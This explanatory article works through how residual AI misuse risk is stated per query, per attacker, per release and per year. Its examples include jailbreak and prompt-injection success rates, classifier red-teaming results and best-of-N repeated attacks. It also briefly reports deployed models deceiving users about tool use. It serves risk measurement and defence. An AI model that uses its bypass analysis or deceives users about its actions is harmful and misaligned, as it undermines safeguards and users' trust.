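# Units of residual misuse risk: per query, per attacker, per model release and per year

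## What residual misuse risk is, and what a unit of risk must specify

Residual misuse risk is the risk that remains, after safeguards are in place, of people using an AI model to cause serious harm. Developers and outside analysts may state it as a probability per query (one message to a model), per determined attacker, per model release or per year, or as an expected number of deaths. A determined attacker is a person or small group who makes a sustained attempt at large-scale harm and keeps trying after refusals. Figures for the same risk can differ by a factor of a million depending on the unit, so readers need to know what a figure counts before they can judge whether the risk is acceptable.

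### Safeguards and the risk they leave

A safeguard is any measure that keeps a model from helping to cause harm. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, deals mainly with technical measures that developers build to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes the safeguards a well-protected model might have. Training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, which are separate programs, screen each query and answer and block the harmful ones. Identity checks make it hard for banned users to return, and the developer reports the worst cases to the authorities. The developer also updates the defences every day and pays outsiders who find weaknesses.

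Those updates matter because protection that is adequate on release day can weaken as people find new ways around it. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* puts measures that keep other safeguards working in a separate class, called maintenance safeguards.

A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of prompting a model that gets it to answer requests its safeguards should block. Many work only once or twice. A universal jailbreak works on nearly all harmful queries in a domain, such as biology or cyberattacks, so whoever has it can keep getting help.

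Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, express risk as a hazard divided by the safeguards against it, so better safeguards can make the risk as small as anyone likes, but never zero. The ocean, for example, is a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing in a rowboat and a small one to someone crossing in a liner.

Current safeguards are some way from that ideal. The AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though its experts now need more time to find them for some models and types of request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that attackers still succeed at a high rate, despite progress in layering several safeguards on one model.

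Protection also varies widely between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI (2026) ran the same automated attacks against four leading models and estimated what a low-effort attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak. It defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked in every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

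Prices like these are useful for comparing models, but they measure effort rather than risk. Converting $14,000 into a probability of mass death also requires estimates of how many people would try, how much the answers would help them and how much damage a successful attack would do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says more generally that evaluation results cannot express risk by themselves, and it finds little guidance on how to use them in a risk model.

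### Why a bare percentage is ambiguous

Suppose a developer announces a residual risk of 0.1%. A reader can't tell from the figure alone whether it means the share of harmful queries (those the safeguards should block) that the model answers, the share of determined attackers who get useful help, or the chance that somebody uses the model to kill thousands of people in a given year. Answering 0.1% of harmful queries might reflect fairly good safeguards, but a 0.1% annual chance of killing on that scale would alarm almost anyone.

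When a probability is given without a denominator, people supply different ones. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. To a meteorologist, it means that some rain falls on three out of ten days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose that reading. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, the most common answer was that it would rain for 30% of the time, and people most often picked the meteorologists' reading as the least appropriate of the three options.

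In their other example, which is closer to misuse, a psychiatrist used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many of his patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. A chance per attacker differs from a chance per query in the same way, with attackers in place of patients and queries in place of encounters. An attacker who is refused almost every time may still get what they want over a long attempt.

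*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) gives a practical rule for medicine, which is to state the group and the time period a risk applies to. "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" is incomplete because it leaves out both, while "Every year 10% of people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" includes them.

### The six parts of a risk statement

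Most formal definitions treat risk as a combination of likelihood and severity. Article 3 of the EU's AI Act does so, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses nearly the same words. The unit of a risk therefore comes from the units of likelihood and severity. In an example from TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, a probability per year and a loss in euros combine into euros per year. If the loss is measured in lives, the unit is deaths per year.

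For misuse, a complete statement has to fix six things:

1. The event counted. This can be a bypass, useful help to an attacker, or deaths. Testers usually count bypasses because they can watch them happen. Their usual measure, the attack success rate, is the share of attempted bypasses, in a stated test, that produce a harmful answer. Koessler and colleagues note a trade-off here: the likelihood of an intermediate event is usually easier to estimate than the likelihood of the final harm, but it is harder to decide how much of it to accept.
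2. Its severity. For an attack this is normally a number of deaths, though it can be injuries or money. A bypass has a severity too. Clymer and colleagues grade each answer from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for an answer as helpful as the model would give without safeguards.
3. The exposure, meaning whatever the risk is counted against: queries, attackers, releases, years or people. A release is one model that users can reach, for as long as it stays available. Other industries differ on this as well, with aviation limits per flight-hour and nuclear limits per reactor-year. Counting attackers also needs a cut-off, and Clymer and colleagues count only attempts that last more than two weeks.
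4. The period. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months would suit the business cycle, but they add that developing a biological weapon may take several years. A one-year window would miss harm from an attempt that began inside it and succeeded later.
5. The baseline. Baseline risk is the risk that would exist if the model were not available. Marginal risk is what one model or developer adds to a stated baseline, and absolute risk is the total. The awkward question is whether the baseline world contains competitors' models. If it does, Koessler and colleagues warn, each company may behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to.
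6. Whose risk it is. Individual risk is one person's yearly chance of being killed. Societal risk is the yearly chance of an event that kills many people at once. Geography comes in here too: the US nuclear regulator looks at individuals within one mile of a plant and at the population within 50 miles, whereas misuse of a model that people use worldwide could do harm anywhere.

The same six parts apply to any risk tolerance (also called a risk threshold), which is a stated limit on how much risk is acceptable.

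It is easy to leave out part of a unit of risk. Koessler and colleagues, for example, describe a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with a system's instructions. The event is clear, the exposure is one deployment, and the word "increase" implies a baseline. But they give no period, and acquiring a weapon does not imply any particular number of deaths. The increase could also mean either 0.01 percentage points or one ten-thousandth of the previous risk. They meant this only as a passing illustration, and they later ask for most of these details in the same paper.

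### Probabilities, rates and expected values

A probability is the chance that a stated event happens, and it can't exceed 1. A rate is the number of events per unit of exposure, such as attacks per year, and it can be any size. When events are rare, the yearly rate nearly equals the probability of at least one event in the year, so people use them interchangeably with little harm. When events are common, the two numbers differ. If attacks arrive at random at an average of one a year, about 37% of years have none, so the probability of at least one attack in a year is about 63%.

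An expected value is an average over possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Expected annual deaths are the expected number of harmful events per year times the average deaths per event. Expected deaths from different sources can be added together, but the figure doesn't distinguish a small chance of many deaths from a certainty of fewer. A 1 in 10,000 chance each year that a million people die comes to 100 expected deaths a year, the same as the certain loss of 100 people every year. Kaplan and Garrick reject "probability times consequence" as a definition of risk because it equates cases like these. They prefer "probability and consequence", and would show the whole curve of how likely each level of damage is.

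They also separate two things that both get called probability. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, which anyone could, at least in concept, measure. A probability, in their usage, expresses a state of knowledge about something that may happen only once. An attack success rate is a frequency, because testers can send more queries and count again. The chance that somebody carries out a mass-casualty attack next year is a judgement, even when experts estimate it carefully. A safety document might give both as 0.1%, but a reader should trust the first figure much more than the second.

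### The chain that links the units

All the units belong to one multiplication:

*expected extra deaths per year = determined attackers per year × chance that each gets help × uplift × deaths per success*

Uplift is an attacker's chance of success with the model's help minus the chance without it. It must enter the chain as a difference rather than a ratio, because doubling a tiny chance adds far fewer successes than doubling a large one. Koessler and colleagues illustrate this with heart attacks and shark attacks. If deaths from each rose by 5%, heart attacks would account for nearly all the extra deaths, because sharks kill so few people.

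Multiplying the number of attackers per year by the fraction of attackers the model helps gives helped attackers per year. Multiplying that by the uplift, in extra successful attacks per helped attacker, and then by deaths per successful attack gives expected extra deaths per year. Without the first factor, the result is expected extra deaths per attacker. The fraction of attackers helped depends on how many harmful queries each attacker sends and how often the model answers one. A figure per release has to cover the whole time the model stays available.

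The chain is simplified. It assumes an attacker either gets help or doesn't, and it treats the number of attackers as fixed, even though a helpful model might tempt more people to try. Clymer and colleagues propose an uplift model with a similar structure, but in theirs the chance of success depends on how long an attacker keeps trying.

### An invented example

The example below is invented. Its figures are round to make the conversions easy to follow, and none is an estimate for a real model, group of attackers or weapon.

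A hypothetical model receives 1 billion queries a day and stays available for 18 months. Each year, 20 determined attackers use it. Each sends 1,000 disguised harmful queries, and the model answers 1 in 1,000 of them. The model's help raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.01% to 0.1%, and a successful attack kills 100,000 people.

| Input | Value | Where it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Queries from all users | 1 billion a day | Figures per query |
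| Time the model stays available | 18 months | Figures per release |
| Determined attackers | 20 a year | First factor of the chain |
| Disguised harmful queries per attacker | 1,000 | Chance of getting help |
| Share of those queries that the model answers | 1 in 1,000 | Chance of getting help |
| Chance of success without help | 0.01% | Uplift |
| Chance of success with help | 0.1% | Uplift |
| Deaths per success | 100,000 | Last factor of the chain |

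Here, 0.1% is both the share of disguised harmful queries that the model answers and the chance that an attacker who gets help succeeds. The two are equal by coincidence, and changing one would not by itself change the other. The inputs also don't specify how many answers an attacker needs before they amount to real help, or whether one refusal makes the next more likely. Converting risk per query into risk per attacker requires assumptions about both.

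## Stating risk per query

A per-query figure is the number of failures divided by the number of queries. Developers divide by all the queries a model receives, by a set of harmful queries that testers wrote, or by a set of deliberate attempts to bypass the safeguards. People call all three results a failure rate.

### Three denominators for the same failures

In the invented example, the attackers together send 20,000 disguised harmful queries a year and get 20 answers, so the model fails on 1 in 1,000 bypass attempts. Over the same year it receives 365 billion queries from everyone. The same 20 answers are about 5.5 in 100 billion of all traffic. One multiplication connects the two figures:

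*failures per query of all traffic = share of traffic that is bypass attempts × failures per bypass attempt*

Only the last factor depends on the safeguards. If ordinary use of the model doubled, the rate across all traffic would fall to about 2.7 in 100 billion, but the attackers would still get their 20 answers.

| Denominator | Where the queries come from | What the rate describes | Invented example |
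|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | A sample of users' real conversations | How common failures are in everyday use | 5.5 in 100 billion |
| Harmful test queries | Testers who write harmful requests, usually without disguise | How reliably the model refuses a direct request | Not specified |
| Bypass attempts | People or programs trying to defeat the safeguards | How well the safeguards hold up under attack | 1 in 1,000 |

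### Rates over all traffic

Sampling real conversations and counting the failures gives a failure rate over all traffic, but a new model has no real conversations to sample before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI instead reuse conversations with the previous model. They cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next answer, and have another model grade it. After release, they grade real answers the same way to check the predicted rate.

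One study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed content and misaligned actions such as deceiving the user about tool use. Most forecasts of how often these behaviours would occur came within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search the web. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Overall, the forecasting method did no better than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It did beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and developers most need to know about changes like these.

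The "all traffic" sample also leaves out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and everything that came through the API, the interface programmers use. An attacker who worked only through the API would not appear in it.

For rare and severe misuse, sample size is the bigger difficulty. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. In the invented example, which is far more extreme, a random sample of 1.3 million queries would have about a 1 in 14,000 chance of including any of the 20 harmful answers. OpenAI rates traditional tests as better for rare but severe risks, and simulation as better for seeing the range of problems in ordinary traffic.

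### Rates per harmful test query

Traditional tests send the model only requests that it should refuse, not ordinary traffic. Developers publish the results in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its safety tests. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1 gave harmless responses to 98.76% of violating requests, give or take 0.29 points, which means about 1 in 80 responses was harmful. The requests were single messages in English on many topics from Anthropic's usage policy, and one response to each was graded.

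More recent figures are not clearly better. *Section 8*, a summary of part of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives 97.84%, or about 1 failure in 46, 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic changes the test between cards. It added policy areas and replaced some prompts for Opus 4.1, and by the time of Mythos Preview it had added a category for illegal and controlled substances. A gap of about a point between two cards could therefore come from the model or from the questions.

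An overall rate also combines requests with very different stakes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a harmless rate slightly below that of Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons and got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Someone worried about mass-casualty attacks would want the biological weapons figure by itself.

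Some developers deliberately test models on harder requests. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real traffic and from red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. It reports that Astra handles them more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless requests. Such tests are useful for finding weaknesses, but their failure rates depend heavily on how hard the chosen prompts are. Williams and colleagues checked how well an earlier set of difficult prompts predicted changes in ordinary traffic. Among behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of change correctly 54% of the time, compared with 92% for simulation.

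The result also depends on how many answers the testers collect. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal once and a harmful answer the next time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, 2026) sent 313 undisguised harmful queries to five small open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. When they removed the randomness and took one answer per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries. When they restored the randomness and took 10,000 answers per query, 74% of the queries produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but the larger figures count queries that failed at least once and don't measure how often each one failed.

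### Rates per bypass attempt

The best-documented figures for bypass attempts come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained classifiers on examples that a model generated from their written rules about permitted and forbidden content. They then made 5,681 bypass attempts on ten queries about chemical weapons, using techniques kept out of the training data. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with refusal training but no classifiers, and less than 5% of the time when the classifiers were added.

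The 86% depends a lot on how Sharma and colleagues chose the attempts. They excluded any that failed even against a model with no safety training, which raises the success rate. They also tested a sample of queries from an earlier human red-teaming exercise. Those attacks succeeded only about 14% of the time against the model with refusal training and no classifiers, and only 16% of the time against a model without safety training. Sharma and colleagues think the red-teamers had often changed the question so much to get past the safeguards that the answer no longer counted as harmful. The grading rules also differed somewhat, but 86% and 14% are both attack success rates for refusal training alone.

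A system can also easily achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything. In more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming in the earlier exercise, nobody found a universal jailbreak, but that prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 conversations, though this estimate is fairly rough because it is based on 19 extra refusals.

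*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the successor to this work, uses a different numerator, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities. Red-teamers were asked to find one method that would answer eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it answered more than five of the eight with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The rate is the number of these vulnerabilities divided by the number of queries the red-teamers sent.

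The paper compares four systems. The last-generation system checks questions and answers separately, while the exchange classifier checks each answer together with its question. The two-stage system uses little compute to screen every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The production system does this first screening with a probe, a very small classifier that takes the protected model's internal activity as input.

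| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production | about 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The production system's figure of 0.0051 per 1,000 queries roughly measures how much searching it takes to find a vulnerability, about 200,000 queries for each one. It is not the chance that a harmful query gets an answer, because someone who has found a vulnerability can use it to get answers to most of the questions. The system's failure rate on that person's later queries could be very high.

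The ranking of the systems is less certain than it looks in the table, because the counts are small. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, finding one in 198,000 queries is consistent at 95% confidence with any true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000, a range that includes the last-generation system's 0.0187. Cunningham and colleagues have other evidence in the newer system's favour. For example, nobody found a method that got it to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model, whereas four methods had done so against the last generation. Still, such results depend on the red-teamers' skill. No participant in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and a lot of effort.

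### What zero failures in n tests shows

A developer who sees no failures at all can't conclude that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the true rate is *p* and testers send *n* queries. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, since any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is nearly −*p*, so:

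*95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n*

If 3,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. That is also the true rate for bypass attempts in the invented example, where a developer would see no failures in 3,000 such tests about one time in twenty. A single failure in *n* tests raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*.

Before looking at the results for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of 0.003% or more, which they took as the lowest rate they could detect. The formula gives the same rate for 100,000 clean conversations. Much lower rates soon become impractical to demonstrate. To show that harmful answers make up at most 5.5 in 100 billion of all traffic, the developer in the example would need about 55 billion clean queries, or 55 days of the model's entire traffic.

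The bound relies on strong assumptions, including that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only half, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. Williams et al. and Angell et al. both use language models as graders, and both warn that these make mistakes.

The bound also assumes that the tests are independent random draws from the queries it is meant to cover. Sending one query 3,000 times gives a bound for that query alone, and even small changes in wording can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful queries in 25 ways, with no attempt to trick the safeguards. For one query about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Thousands of clean tests with the original wording would not have revealed the higher risk.

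Attackers make the problem worse because they change their queries in response to refusals, so their queries are not a random sample. Even if a model passes every test on last month's bypasses, the results give no statistical bound on the risk from next month's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

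### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Testers can learn more from each query by measuring how close the model came to failing on it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows a specified behaviour, such as giving instructions for a dangerous chemical. A query the model has just refused might have an elicitation probability of 1 in 5 or 1 in 5 million.

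An average hides these differences. Imagine 10,000 queries that each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of a harmful answer, and another 10,000 of which one has a 50% chance and the rest have none. Both sets have the same average rate. In the second, whoever finds the one bad query gets help half the time they send it. The forecasts are therefore mostly about the worst queries, and they work like this:

1. Take between a hundred and a thousand test queries and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
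2. Turn each probability into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, predicts a line like this for many kinds of data.
4. Extend the line. If its slope is *a* and its intercept is *b*, the score that only 1 query in *n* reaches is −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*. The slope is negative, so the score goes up with *n*. Converting it back into a probability gives the forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

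Jones and colleagues tried this on model-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all their test sizes, it was that close 72% of the time. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Low forecasts are the dangerous ones because they give people false reassurance.

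They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer anywhere in a deployment. With 1,000 test queries, these forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, which is a wide margin for a safety decision. The simpler method was off by a factor of about 300.

Most of these tests tracked the probability of one harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of saying the same thing. In a smaller trial with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword that signals useful instructions. Forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

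It is unclear how far the method can extrapolate. The researchers simulated deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test set, but going from 1,000 test queries to one day of the invented model's traffic means a factor of a million. They expect the line to hold beyond the range they simulated, but checking that would take millions to billions of queries. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same source and that attackers do not adapt.

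Measuring the probability of a rare harmful answer normally takes many samples, but Angell and colleagues found a way to use fewer. They sampled answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which gives harmful answers often, and weighted each answer by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's. This generally took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. They then used estimates from 30% of their 7,725 reworded queries to predict how bad the worst of the remaining 70% would be, and the predictions tracked the results closely. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on small models that answer a single message without reasoning first.

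*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a method that does not require access to the weights. It estimates how often ordinary prompts would make ten open-weight models and two frontier ones use extreme amounts of computing resources. This behaviour is quite different from answering weapons queries, but the paper shows that outsiders can estimate rare behaviour in models whose weights they cannot see.

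### What per-query figures are good for

Per-query figures work best for comparing two versions of a safeguard on the same queries. To choose between classifier designs, Cunningham and colleagues set each one to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary chats, then compare attack success rates on about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges. Because the false positive rates are equal, a lower success rate means a better classifier, at least against those attacks. Their best probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. For this comparison, it matters little whether real attackers would succeed at the same rate.

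The unit also suits decisions about false positives, for which all traffic is the right denominator. If the invented model refused 0.05% of its traffic, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their production system, it would refuse 500,000 queries a day. The determined attackers send about 55 a day, so nearly everyone affected by a change in the threshold would be other users.

Developers adjust this balance in both directions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic temporarily chose a wider safety margin against cyber jailbreaks and accepted more false positives while it worked on the classifiers. To judge either decision, a reader would need to know how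 both refusals and harmful answers changed, and the 85% figure covers only refusals.

None of these rates is much use by itself for estimating harm, since the other factors in the chain are missing. The rates also don't show who got the answers. In the invented example, the 20 answers a year could go one to each attacker, or all to one person who kept trying until something worked.

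## Getting from queries to a determined attacker

Determined attackers keep trying after refusals, so the result of any single query matters little to them. To turn a rate per query into the chance that an attacker succeeds, an analyst needs to know how many queries the attacker sends and how many answers they need, and must make an assumption about who gets the answers.

### The repeated-tries formula

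Call *p* the chance that the model answers one disguised harmful query, and *n* the number of such queries an attacker sends. If the tries are independent, so that a refusal doesn't change the odds on the next try, the model refuses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, as in a test with no failures. This gives:

*chance of at least one answer = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

In the example, *p* is 1 in 1,000 and *n* is 1,000. The chance of getting no answer is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so each attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Of the 20 attackers in a year, 12 or 13 would get an answer. A developer could therefore truthfully announce either that this model refuses 99.9% of disguised harmful queries or that most determined attackers get an answer out of it.

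While *n* × *p* is small, the chance per attacker is close to *n* × *p*, so ten queries give just under 1%. The chance then rises more slowly with each added query, and it takes about 3,000 queries to reach 95%. A developer can also use the formula to find the failure rate needed to meet a target. Limiting an attacker to a 1% chance of getting any answer in 1,000 tries requires a failure rate of about 1 in 100,000 per try, a hundred times lower than in the example.

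### Unequal attackers

Now suppose the chance of success differs between attackers. One per cent of them have a bypass that works 10% of the time, and the other 99% have nothing that works. The average failure rate per query is still 0.1% (1% × 10%). An attacker with the bypass gets about 100 answers from 1,000 queries and is practically certain to get at least one. So only 1% of attackers get help, compared with 63% before. With 20 attackers a year, one attacker gets help every five years on average.

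With the same *n* and the same average *p*, the formula gives its highest result when all attackers are equal. A developer can therefore treat 63% as an upper bound, provided that one answer is all an attacker needs. If attackers need more than one, the bound no longer holds:

| Answers needed | Chance per attacker, failures spread evenly | Chance per attacker, 1% hold a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 1% |
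| 2 | 26% | 1% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 1% |
| 24 | practically zero | 1% |

"Practically zero" here means about 5 × 10⁻²⁵, or 6 × 10⁻²⁵ with the usual Poisson approximation. At five or more answers, the order of the two cases reverses.

A per-query failure rate alone therefore cannot rank two systems. A second model could have half the failure rate, 0.05%, with all the failures coming from the 0.5% of attackers who have a bypass that works on 10% of queries. If one answer is enough to do the damage, the second model is much safer, because an attacker has a 0.5% chance of success against it and a 63% chance against the first. If the damage takes 24 answers, the first model is almost perfectly safe, even though it fails on twice as many queries.

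In practice, some users face weaker safeguards than others, sometimes on purpose. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes vetted customers who use its models without the classifiers that block biological and chemical weapons queries. One life sciences company can have up to 10,000 of these exemptions. A much larger gap lasted eleven months, during which contractors' conversations went without those classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An attacker among the contractors would have faced far weaker safeguards than the public did, and a test of the public product would not have detected the gap.

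### How much help an attacker needs

Anthropic bases much of its February assessment on the assumption that making a biological weapon would take months and that a non-expert would need guidance on "dozens of queries" over weeks, if not months. The 24 answers in the table are the fewest that "dozens" can mean.

The assumption that attackers need dozens of answers determines which bypasses Anthropic worries about most. In a safeguards report from May 2025, Anthropic was already most concerned about universal jailbreaks that yield detailed and accurate answers. In February it gave lower priority to bypasses that work only briefly or make the model's answers worse. These priorities make sense if the assumption is right, because occasional lucky answers almost never add up to 24.

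Anthropic says it can't be confident about this. A non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out with no more help from a model. Anthropic still thinks that someone with months to spend would benefit far more from continuing help. Even if that is wrong, Anthropic expects its classifiers to reduce the risk, because they are meant to block brief requests too and many bypasses seem to degrade the answers. But it has less confidence in its safeguards then.

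Anthropic's earlier analysis expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on 1 day in every 5 to 10, or less. At 1 day in 10, a 60-day project would include about six such days. An attacker who needs help throughout would be without it 90% of the time, while one who needs only a single session would have a 99.8% chance of at least one suitable day, if the days are independent. They probably aren't, since a jailbreak that works today will often work tomorrow, and this lowers the figure. The expectation looks too pessimistic so far, because in February 2026 Anthropic knew of no such public jailbreak in the previous six months or more.

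### Measured success after many attempts

Some of the best published data on repeated attempts concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. These results show how success grows with the number of attempts. They don't estimate how often someone would get help with a weapon, because the attacker is a third party rather than the user.

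The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the figures for Opus 4.5, which come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat and are for the model operating a graphical interface with extended thinking and no extra safeguards. The last column applies the repeated-tries formula to the success rate of a single attack on each model.

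| Model | Attempts | Measured success | Success if tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | n/a |
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 1 | 17.8% | n/a |
| Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% |

The formula is fairly accurate at 10 attempts but inaccurate at 100. The likely reason is again inequality, this time between targets, since some fail after a few attempts and others withstand a great many. The single-attempt figure is also a poor guide on its own, because a reader who saw only 4.7% would not guess that a persistent attacker succeeds more than half the time.

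The setting matters as much as the number of attempts. Safeguards lowered the figure for Opus 4.6 at 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of the 200 attempts on the same model succeeded, even without safeguards.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. On another Gray Swan test, success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In Anthropic's own software, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. By the three-over-*n* rule, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, even if the scenarios are a fair sample of real ones. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 roughly matches or beats Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the company publishes.

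Many developers don't publish success rates for repeated attempts. In VentureBeat's 2026 comparison of safety documents, Anthropic reported results for Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and at 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt injection results for Gemini 3. A single score can't be converted into an attacker's overall chance of success without guessing how that chance grows with more attempts.

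### Why success follows something like a power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied what happens when someone tries many variations of a harmful request until one works. Success on any one try looked like luck. They found no significant relationship between the variations that worked and the content of the request, and models shown the successful and unsuccessful attempts couldn't identify what set them apart.

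Their success rates nevertheless improved more slowly than the repeated-tries formula predicts, roughly following a power law in the number of tries. A simple case shows why. Suppose that requests differ in *p*, and that *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average share of requests still refused after *n* tries is then:

*average of (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 / (n + 1)*

After 9 tries, 10% of requests are still unanswered. If every request had the average *p* of 50%, only 0.2% would be. The chance that any one request is still unanswered falls exponentially with the number of tries, but the easy requests are answered early, so those left are increasingly hard ones. More generally, if the density of *p* near zero is proportional to *p*ᵃ⁻¹, the unanswered share after *n* tries is roughly proportional to *n*⁻ᵃ when *n* is large. The more requests there are with tiny values of *p*, the smaller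 *a* is, and the less an attacker gains from persistence.

Some researchers use this pattern to predict success at 1,000 tries from results at 100, but researchers disagree about how far to trust such predictions. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) accepts that averaging unequal rates produces power laws or something close to them, but finds that the attack success rate doesn't follow a clean one. Other work had reported that the power law gives way to exponential growth at large *n*. *Escaping Alignment* attributes this to the limited size of the datasets. That fits the arithmetic, because a finite set has a hardest request, and once only that request is left, the curve follows its exponential.

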